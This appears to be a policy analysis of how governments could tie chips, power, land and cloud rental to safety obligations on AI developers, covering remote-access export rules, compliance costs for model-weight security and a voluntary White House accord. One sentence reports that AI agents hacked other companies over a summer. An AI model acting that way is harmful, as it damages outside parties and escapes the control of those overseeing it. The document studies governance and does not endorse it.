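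Malaysia's behavior suggests that this pressure works, at least for tracking chips. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the country introduced controls on the movement of US AI chips in 2025 after pressure from Washington. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that, after the November rule, Johari told operators who wanted US chips that "you have to comply with the US rules and regulations". He also reassured them that the rules affected only the most advanced US chips and urged them to continue their projects.

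The US government can also act directly against companies in a host country. On November 12, Johari said that Malaysia had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a local unit of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, over allegations that it had supplied Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers. The United States has since blacklisted Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and several other affiliates.

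Washington could try to use the same power to impose security standards on US developers abroad. The simplest place to start would be their exemption in the five newly listed countries, which already depends on monthly reports. The Commerce Department could also require developers to protect model weights to keep the exemption, though it might need clearer legal authority for a condition that has little to do with chip diversion.

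Suppose that condition cost a developer $1 billion. If the developer could open in Norway as soon as in Malaysia, it would choose Norway to avoid the cost. If opening in Norway took six months longer, the delay would cost $1.2 billion, so the developer would accept the condition in Malaysia unless it had a quicker site at home. To keep developers from avoiding the condition, the United States would have to persuade Norway and other allies to adopt the same standard or require licenses for shipments to them as well.

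## Renting computing power from cloud providers

A developer can rent chips from a cloud provider instead of building its own data center. It sends its code and data over a network to the provider's machines, trains its model there and copies the result back. The provider buys the chips, gets any export license they need, leases the site and arranges the power.

A government that attaches safety obligations to chips, land or power may therefore bind only the provider. At OpenAI's Abilene campus, the energy company Lancium controls the land. Crusoe builds the data centers, Oracle leases them and fills them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. A safety clause in the land lease would bind Crusoe, and a condition on the chip sale would bind Oracle. As at Portsmouth, OpenAI would be bound only if its own contract included these obligations.

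A government can require a cloud provider to pass its terms on to customers. The evaluation clause of Executive Order 14141 partly did this by covering any model at the site, including a tenant's. But a provider can also refuse the government's offer and instead burn gas for power, build on private land or go abroad. Its customers then benefit from those alternatives without having to arrange them.

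### Hours, clusters and whole data centers

In the simplest form of rental, called on demand, a customer pays by the hour for a server, usually one with eight chips, and can stop at any time. In 2025, list prices for an H100 chip ran from roughly $2 an hour at small specialist clouds to about $7 at the largest ones. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips at once on the same fast network, which providers don't promise to on-demand customers.

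A developer can instead reserve a cluster, a fixed number of connected chips, for months or years. The developer pays whether or not it uses the chips, and the provider can borrow against the contract to buy the machines. In 2025, OpenAI signed three contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave, worth up to $22.4 billion in total.

For the largest projects, the provider builds a data center for a single customer. Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI, reportedly for $300 billion over about five years. That is about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, slightly more than the $10 to $12 billion that Pandey and colleagues estimate a cloud company earns.

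Their estimate of $10 to $12 billion a year for a gigawatt campus implies a price of $1.52 to $1.83 per chip-hour. Such a campus holds about 750,000 H100-equivalents, which provide 6.57 billion chip-hours a year.

| Form | Commitment | Price per H100-equivalent hour | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | None | About $2–7 (2025 list prices) | No, but suitable for experiments and smaller models |
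| Reserved cluster | Months to several years | Negotiated, usually below the on-demand price | Yes, if enough chips share one network |
| Data center for one tenant | Usually five years or more | About $1.50–1.80 (estimate) | Yes |

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,500 H100s running for three months. This would cost $107 to $128 million at the long-contract price, not including experiments and failed runs. The largest runs now probably use much more computing power.

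### Renting from competitors

Leading developers already rent computing power on a large scale, often from companies that compete with them. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which trains its own models. The same agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Within a week, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

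Anthropic's Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, but Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A month later it committed to spend $30 billion on cloud computing from Microsoft. Meta reportedly agreed in August 2025 to pay Google more than $10 billion for cloud computing over six years.

These deals suggest that coalition members might still rent to a holdout. Google earns revenue from Anthropic even while losing some chatbot customers to it. To close this route, a coalition would need to ban its members from renting to holdouts, which could raise the same antitrust problem as a pact among chip suppliers.

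A developer can start within weeks if a cloud provider has a suitable cluster free, long before even the fastest government site could open. But renting doesn't add chips or electricity, so if every large cluster is under contract, the developer has to wait for the provider to build another, and the provider faces the same shortages of turbines and transformers as everyone else.

### How Chinese companies rented the chips they couldn't buy

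Chinese companies' use of US chips in Malaysia and its neighbors is the best-documented case of renting to get around a government control. Since October 2023, US rules have barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use in other countries. But the rules did not expressly mention renting, so the rentals were apparently legal under the government's enforcement of the rules at the time.

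The evidence on particular companies consists mostly of allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* mentions claims that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia to get around the restrictions. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* says that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, and that CNBC reported in November that Moonshot had also sought access in Europe. US officials suspect the Singaporean company Megaspeed of selling remote access to Chinese firms, according to McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

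Sales figures fit the same pattern. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the controls began. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. The increase is only suggestive, because a billing address doesn't show where the chips went or who used them.

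The US Bureau of Industry and Security has written a new rule to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A US developer that disliked a safety condition would have less reason to rent than a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips, but it would find a provider more easily, because no law stops a US cloud company from renting to a US developer that has refused safety obligations.

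### Why cloud service wasn't an export

Export law developed around things that cross borders, but a customer in Beijing can use a chip in Johor without the chip moving. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". Cloud companies relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

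The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the bureau can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bureau could then require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize companies that provided it without one. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the bill had not cleared the Senate by November 17, according to Mint.

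Congress may also stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions to do this, into the annual defense bill. A revised version circulating in November would have made the ban permanent for the most advanced chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the provisions have a good chance of becoming law.

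The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The rule restricts what the owner of an exported chip may do with it. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had itself urged Congress to pass the Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that request to argue that the bureau lacked the authority to issue it.

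### Section 744.24

Section 744.24 of the November rule covers rental. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The section applies wherever the foreign data center is, in Norway as well as Malaysia. Suppliers can't use the usual license exceptions, and officials decide applications case by case.

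Suppose a supplier wants to send 2,000 H100s to a data center in Norway, where an Irish company plans to rent 900 of them. The supplier must ask the data center for its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the Irish company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the 900 chips count as computing power for a Chinese company. Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so the 900 chips add up to 14.2 million and the supplier needs a license.

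Small changes to the example bring in the other parts of the rule:

- If the data center won't provide its customer records, the supplier is presumed to know that the sale is prohibited, unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping.
- If the Irish company rents 600 chips in Norway and 300 in Sweden, the total is the same as long as the two sites are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.
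- If the Irish company has no Chinese owner but trains a model for a Chinese client, its use counts too, according to Katten.
- If the chips are already in Norway when the Chinese-owned customer arrives, the data center needs the bureau's permission to serve it. This applies even if the data center's current owner had no part in the original shipment.

The last point matters most for a government that wants to control rental, because this condition applies for as long as someone uses the chips, whereas an ordinary condition on a sale applies only when they are sold.

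It isn't entirely clear whether the limit applies to each data center's total or to each customer group's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power supplied to "companies" in the plural, which suggests a single total for each data center. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit under the first reading but not the second.

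The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the supplier files details with the bureau. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

National Law Review explains that Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centers in the United States because the chips in them haven't been exported. Under the November rule, then, a Chinese company can still rent the same chips in Texas unless another restriction applies to it. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

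The bureau also claims that some of this rental was illegal all along. It says the 2023 rule already required a license when a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's capacity. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". If courts accept those claims, providers could face penalties for contracts they signed when the bureau's public advice seemed to allow them.

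### How small the threshold is

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. National Law Review calculated how much hardware it takes to exceed a combined TPP of 12 million. The power estimates below include cooling and other equipment.

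| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold | Approximate site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.7 MW |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 | 0.6 MW |

A frontier cluster with 750,000 H100-equivalents has almost 12 billion TPP, about a thousand times the threshold. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s, which is about the threshold, would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

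They could still train a useful model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 H100s could do that much work in about five months. The bureau's limit is therefore low enough to slow companies well behind the frontier. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice as much computing power a year without a license.

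### Nvidia's own limit

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the November rule appeared. It told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their services in future contracts should go to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited by UA.News. CNBC later reported, citing two people familiar with private communications, that Nvidia would not sell to companies that rent more than 50 percent of their chips to Chinese firms. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the limit as a share of revenue instead. A provider that charged Chinese customers more than others could meet a limit based on chips but exceed one based on revenue.

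Nvidia's 50 percent limit is much looser than section 744.24 for large providers but stricter for small ones. A company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese firms and satisfy Nvidia, but it would reach the federal threshold of 12 million TPP at about 758 H100s in a linked network. A company that rented 600 of its 1,000 H100s to Chinese firms would stay under the federal threshold but lose Nvidia as a supplier. Nvidia may have chosen 50 percent to limit its own legal risk, since that figure matches the bureau's reading of the 2023 rule.

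The company also announced on November 30 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where its chips are. Location data would help auditors find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't identify the customers who rent computing power.

Nvidia had a strong incentive to set these limits. The US government was investigating the diversion of its chips, and Nvidia had warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action. Nvidia faces no similar threat over the safety practices of the US developers that use its chips.

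### Adapting the machinery to safety conditions

Governments could use many of the same tools for safety. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could keep records of large customers, verify what they do, secure their models and sometimes cut off those that break the rules. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, and they deal with their customers continuously. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within a day, whereas a federal landlord has little leverage after signing a long lease.

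In the simplest version, a provider would check that a developer had a certificate before renting it a large cluster. A government agency or an approved evaluator would assess the developer's security and testing, and certify it if it passed. This suits providers because they know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually don't know what the model can do. Section 744.24 relies on the location of a customer's headquarters, which companies can check in ownership records. A certificate would make a developer's safety practices almost as easy to check.

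Export rules already require some chip buyers to control who uses their chips. To get H200s under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, a buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register text. A safety condition would change which customers the buyer had to refuse.

Private contracts could extend the terms. Katten recommends that data centers prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate a customer. It also advises lenders to treat export violations as a possible default on their loans. The same clauses could apply to a developer that lost its safety certificate. A lender with billions of dollars at risk would have its own reason to make sure the provider enforced these clauses.

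Providers could also report large training runs. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. That rule does not appear to have been finalized. A narrower bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting wouldn't help much if a provider wanted to protect a valuable customer.

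A provider can spot a possible frontier run from its invoices. If the reporting threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the provider would need to look more closely at any customer that used more than 70 million H100-hours in a year. Many of these customers would be serving chatbot users instead of training, so the provider would have to ask what the chips were for. It could partly check the answer against power use, because training causes sharp swings in demand, which xAI had to smooth with batteries.

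A government can also regulate developers directly and use cloud prices only to decide which systems are covered. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million H100-hours. The duty would apply regardless of who owned the chips, so a developer could not avoid it by renting them.

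### Splitting the work between providers

A customer could stay below a threshold by renting from several providers. Section 744.24 adds up computing power across linked sites, but a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers might not exceed the limit at any of them, and each provider might not know about the other rentals.

Training one frontier model this way would be harder, because the chips normally have to exchange data constantly. But researchers are reducing that need. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team reported that training across eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though the team used small models.

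If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange results every 500 steps, they exchange results about every 83 minutes. A 13-minute delay for each exchange, like the transfer from Abu Dhabi in the earlier example, might then be tolerable. Other work is easy to split between providers and needs no new methods. A developer can generate training data at one provider, run experiments at another and test the model at a third.

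A central register would catch most of this. If every provider reported its large customers and their ultimate parent companies to one agency, the agency could add up each parent's total across providers. Suppliers already file monthly reports with that kind of ownership information for US companies' chips in Malaysia and four other countries, but those reports cover chip shipments, not hours of use.

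### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers have good reasons to keep their work secret from providers, particularly when the provider is a competitor. For example, Anthropic would not want Google to inspect Claude's training data. Some modern chips, including the H100, can encrypt a customer's data so that the company operating the machine can't read it. A rule that relied on providers reading their customers' code or data would conflict with these protections, which also help prevent theft of model weights.

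Most of the checks described above don't need that access. A provider can count chip-hours without seeing the model, and an evaluator can test the model without the provider present. But even usage figures can be commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to infer when a new model is coming. An agency that collected them would become an attractive target for spies.

How much work it takes to check customers depends mainly on the threshold. A gigawatt campus could have at most 75 customers renting 10,000 H100-equivalents each, few enough for staff to examine individually. At section 744.24's threshold, the same campus could have almost a thousand. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists what providers must now find out, including who ultimately benefits from the computing power and whether a previously acceptable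 use has changed. Some providers also expect to lose money, and Udinmwen quotes one reaction to Nvidia's limit that "it will definitely hurt business."

Cloud providers would look for reasons not to suspend their largest customers. If Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, suspending OpenAI would cost Oracle about $60 billion a year in revenue while it still owed money for the buildings and chips. An agency would probably need to decide on suspensions itself and protect providers from being sued for carrying them out.

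### Providers outside the coalition

If only some cloud companies accepted a safety condition, developers unwilling to meet it would rent from the others. Even if Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all accepted one, the 29 percent of the world's AI computing power that they don't own would be about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill almost six one-gigawatt data center campuses. Much of that belongs to AI developers or is in China, so an unwilling developer could rent only part of it. But a frontier developer might need only one campus, which a specialist cloud company could build.

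Governments could make that more expensive by giving their conditional inputs to cloud companies. If cheaper power or faster permits let a participating provider offer a discount, a developer might accept the obligations to get it. At $11 billion a year for a gigawatt, a 2 percent discount over five years would save the developer $1.1 billion, slightly more than the $1 billion of obligations in the earlier examples. The government would need to make sure the provider passed on the benefit, because a cloud company with plenty of customers could keep the money.

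Foreign providers with US chips are easier for Washington to control than domestic ones in one respect, because Section 744.24 already regulates what foreign providers do with the chips after delivery. US providers face no such restriction. A safety condition modeled on Section 744.24 could apply to a rented cluster in Norway before it applied to one in Texas, if the courts accepted that export law allowed it. Congress would have to pass a law to cover domestic providers too.

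Even then, some leading developers would be unaffected because they don't need to rent. Google trains on its own TPUs, and xAI built its Memphis data centers for itself. A condition that applied only to rented chips would put OpenAI and Anthropic at a disadvantage to Google and xAI, and would give any developer with enough money another reason to buy its own chips.

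## How much the alternatives weaken a coalition

Conditions on power, land or purchased chips also affect some developers more than others, so an offer that persuades one company may not persuade its rival. Comparing developers requires knowing how much each gains from having a gigawatt of capacity a month sooner and how much it costs each to meet the obligations. The earlier examples assumed both figures.

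### What a month is worth

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, models the costs, taxes and revenue of a 100-megawatt US data center over 12 years. It puts the data center's total value at about $10 billion and estimates how much of that the owner loses if the data center opens late. The last two columns of this table scale the losses up to a gigawatt.

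| Delay | Loss for 100 MW | Loss for 1 GW | Loss per month for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.78 billion | $593 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.53 billion | $588 million |
| 12 months | $543 million | $5.43 billion | $453 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.77 billion | $487 million |

These losses are more than twice the $200 million a month used in the earlier examples. Much of the gap comes from the revenue assumption. In the model, 100 megawatts earns almost $200 million a month, or about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt, roughly double what Pandey and colleagues estimate for a cloud company. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors call their conclusions tentative, and a gigawatt campus may not behave like ten 100-megawatt ones. The calculations below therefore use $200 million as a low value and $500 million as a high one.

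Both values may be too low for a company racing to build the best model. More computing power helps it build better models, which attract customers and speed up research on the next generation. The Carnegie model doesn't appear to include the value of that advantage.

### What compliance costs

The cost of compliance depends mostly on how much security the government demands. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defined five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop a top-priority attack by the most capable states. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, which is meant to withstand cybercrime gangs and insiders. That guess is now a year and a half old. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that AI data centers may not withstand the best-resourced attackers,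 and that closing the gaps would take substantial investment.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for the top level. They assume an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. To keep such an attacker out, a developer would have to:

- disconnect the network it uses to develop and train its most capable models from all outside networks;
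- keep each copy of the weights in an isolated system within a single facility, run only approved code there, and physically limit how fast data can leave;
- build to the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret information, including shielding against radio emissions;
- vet and monitor staff according to their access, and require two people to authorize critical operations;
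- use AI chips with security features that current commercial chips only partly provide.

There appears to be no public estimate of how much this would add to one developer's costs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published an essay predicting that full-scale SL5 facilities will require "tens of billions in funding". But that figure covers entire government-owned data centers, and an ordinary gigawatt campus also costs tens of billions.

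Secure construction would add roughly $0.8 to $3.4 billion to the cost of the gigawatt Stargate UAE campus, assuming it makes the buildings, power and cooling 10 to 30 percent more expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of the campus at $37.9 billion. IT equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of an AI data center, according to two breakdowns that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, which leaves $7.6 to $11.4 billion for the buildings, power and cooling.

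Slower work could cost more than the building. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. *Implications of the AI security gap* similarly predicts that state-proof security would slow research a lot. If it reduced the useful output of a gigawatt campus by only 5 percent, the developer would lose $2.75 billion over five years, assuming revenue of $11 billion a year. Adding the middle of the construction range brings the total to about $4.9 billion. At the Carnegie model's higher revenue, the lost output comes to $6 billion and the total to $8.1 billion.

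These totals could easily be wrong by half, partly because experts disagree about what SL5 requires. Some experts RAND surveyed thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best attackers.

The timing of a condition also affects its cost. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, and sometimes it can't be added later at all. A developer that builds an ordinary private campus will therefore pay more if it later joins a coalition with strict security rules.

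A government could reduce the cost by asking only for facilities that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 versions of these are possible with proven technology. Such facilities have fixed software and limited connections, which suits national security work better than research or a popular chatbot.

Audits and tests are cheaper still, though they take time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, and that security tests are becoming too expensive because they use so much computing power. A condition that guaranteed several weeks of testing would delay each new model but not the campus.

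### Five kinds of developer

Suppose a government can open a gigawatt campus 18 months after a developer accepts the attached obligations. The next table shows estimates of what each kind of developer could do without that offer. The premiums use the low value of time, $200 million a month. Most of the ranges come from the lead times and power costs in earlier sections.

| Developer | Slowest input to replace | Extra delay | Extra cost | Inducement premium | Control that still applies |
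|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company with its own cloud and chips | Power | 0–6 months | $0.1–2.0 billion | $0.1–3.2 billion | Air and pipeline permits |
| US developer that rents | A large free cluster, or power for a new one | None if a cluster is free, otherwise up to 9 months (assumed) | Up to $2.0 billion | Below zero to $3.8 billion | Permits for the provider's site, and any terms the provider passes on |
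| New US entrant | Finance, then equipment | 12–24 months (assumed) | $0.1–2.4 billion | $2.5–7.2 billion | Permits, plus lenders' and suppliers' terms |
| Developer in an allied country | Power | 6 months if it builds in the US, 16–24 in the UK, South Korea or Germany | Not estimated | $1.2–4.8 billion for the delay alone | Home-country law and permits, and US chip licenses in about 45 countries |
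| Chinese developer | Chips | 16–50 months (assumed share of Huawei's output) | Not estimated | $3.2–10 billion for the delay alone | US export licenses and limits on renting abroad |

For US developers, the extra cost is mainly for three years of on-site power before they get a grid connection. The entrant may also pay up to $460 million more for $1 billion of equipment to get another buyer's place in the queue. The estimate of the entrant's long delay is based on the assumption that lenders won't finance it until it has a customer or a government award.

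A company such as Google has little reason to accept burdensome obligations. It can pay for a power plant itself, order its own chips and use existing data centers while it waits. A developer that rents computing clusters is in a similar position only when a provider has a large one free. xAI owns its data centers but buys its chips, so its position is close to Google's as long as Nvidia keeps selling to it.

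The entrant has much more to gain from the offer, but signing it up does less for safety at first because it has no frontier model yet. It may also be unable to afford strict security. The main benefit comes later. If the company reached the frontier, it would already have secure buildings and trained staff.

For an allied developer, the offer would come from its home government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 34 months from approval to first operation in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. If the German government could open a site in 18 months, it would save a developer 24 months compared with a typical German project, but only six compared with a typical American one. The estimates leave out early planning, so the full timelines are probably longer.

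The Chinese developer's delay depends on how much of Huawei's output it can get. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei's entire output would take 17 months to match a gigawatt campus. A company that got half of it would need 34 months, 16 more than the government's 18, and one that got a quarter would need 68. The extra delay is large, but Washington normally refuses to license the best chips, so a Chinese developer can't get them by improving its safety practices.

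### One case in full

In a hypothetical case, a US developer that rents all its computing power wants another gigawatt. Officials have already chosen a cloud provider for a government site that will open in month 18 with grid power. The developer could instead ask a different provider to build on private land and run the campus on gas engines.

Negotiating that contract takes three months, an assumption. The provider then starts everything at once:

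- The air permit takes seven months and arrives in month 10.
- The building takes 18 months and is ready in month 21.
- The chips also take 18 months and arrive in month 21.
- The engines take 24 months and start running in month 27.

The private campus opens in month 27, nine months after the government's. At $200 million a month, the delay costs $1.8 billion. The provider also passes on about $550 million in extra power costs over three years, which brings the premium for going private to $2.35 billion. If the obligations cost $1 billion, the developer accepts them and saves $1.35 billion.

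Small changes can reverse that decision. If another customer cancels and a provider offers the half-finished campus for month 20, the extra delay falls to two months and the premium to $950 million, so the developer declines. It also declines if officials haven't picked a provider and take nine months to do so, as the Energy Department did at Paducah. The government site then opens in month 27 as well, and its only advantage is $550 million in cheaper power.

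### How many months an offer must save

The next table shows how much sooner the government's site must open for a developer to accept each of three levels of obligation, if the outside route also costs $550 million more. The $100 million for audits and tests is an assumption. Strong security costs $200 million and adds a four-month delay, as in an earlier example, and the SL5 row uses the rough estimates above.

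| Obligations | Compliance cost at $200 million a month | Months the offer must save | Compliance cost at $500 million a month | Months the offer must save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and tests | $0.1 billion | 0 | $0.1 billion | 0 |
| Strong security | $1.0 billion | 2.3 | $2.2 billion | 3.3 |
| SL5 | $4.9 billion | 21.5 | $8.1 billion | 15.1 |

For strong security, the offer has to save one more month at the higher value of time, because the four-month delay also costs more.

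The large US companies might accept strong security, because their outside route can take up to six months longer. But that delay is far too short to persuade them to adopt SL5. At the low value of time, the premium would be $1.75 billion, while the obligations would cost $4.9 billion. The government would have to cover the remaining $3.1 billion for each campus or require SL5 by law.

Officials could also offer help that makes compliance easier. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks would be thorough enough for SL5, and suggest that developers may need government help with vetting. IFP proposes that intelligence agencies share threat information and regularly attack AI companies' systems in exercises to find weaknesses. A developer can't buy equivalent help elsewhere, so having other sources of power or land doesn't weaken this part of the offer. But the help is valuable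 only to a company that already wants strong security.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI) shows what developers will promise when the government offers no inputs in return. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it at a meeting on September 29, 2026. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

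The companies promised to:

- monitor what their models can do during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the process.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

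Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that Trump also discussed data center expansion with the executives that day. But the Accord's published terms neither offer chips, power or land to companies that sign nor withhold anything from those that don't.

The inducement premium was therefore zero, yet six companies joined. The simplest explanation is that the promises required them to change little. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes. Signing may also have helped them avoid stricter rules after a summer in which AI agents hacked other companies. Barrett's work on treaties similarly suggests that an agreement can attract wide membership if it requires little of its members.

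An inducement could have secured promises that the companies weren't already inclined to keep. None of the four specifically covers theft of model weights, for example. By the estimates above, an offer that brought each developer's next campus forward by four months could have covered the cost of strong security. The government could also have withheld this benefit from a company that broke its promises.

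But a single set of terms would have had to suit the developer with the best alternative. That was probably Google, whose premium might have been close to zero. The administration had also given away faster permits under Executive Order 14318.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the Accord's principles. If the Act made those principles legal duties for every developer, officials could save any inducements for stricter obligations, such as high-grade security.

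### Conditions on suppliers

A government could weaken several alternatives at once by setting terms for developers' suppliers. Chip designers and cloud providers would sell only to customers with a security certificate, wherever those customers got their land and power. Nvidia and Google, which have both signed the Accord, designed the chips that supplied 88 percent of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026. But the Accord doesn't require them to refuse any customer, and Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic, haven't signed it.

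Suppliers would need a standard to check against. FAI's *Data center security standards for AI* says existing standards don't adequately cover some risks specific to AI, such as the theft of checkpoints (the copies of a model that developers save during training). IAPS recommends a standard written specifically for AI data centers, which governments could use in their purchasing and export rules. The US standards agency, NIST, has published a first draft of a guideline on the subject.

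Refusing to sell to a holdout would cost suppliers little while chips are scarce, because another customer would buy the chips. Once supply catches up with demand, refusing to equip a gigawatt campus could lose suppliers most of the $27 to $30 billion that its IT equipment costs, and they would probably press for weaker terms.

The more serious problem is competition. Google would help decide whether Anthropic, its rival and customer, could get chips. An agreement among suppliers could also break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A public agency could issue the certificates instead, but it would need a law requiring suppliers in the US market to honor them.

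### Speed instead of acreage or subsidy

Thiergart proposed cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a certain security level. The Carnegie model suggests that the exemptions would be worth more, provided they save time. Doubling the price of electricity costs a 100-megawatt data center $441 million, less than the $543 million it loses from a one-year delay. The effect is proportional to the change in price, so halving the price would save about $221 million, roughly as much as opening four months sooner.

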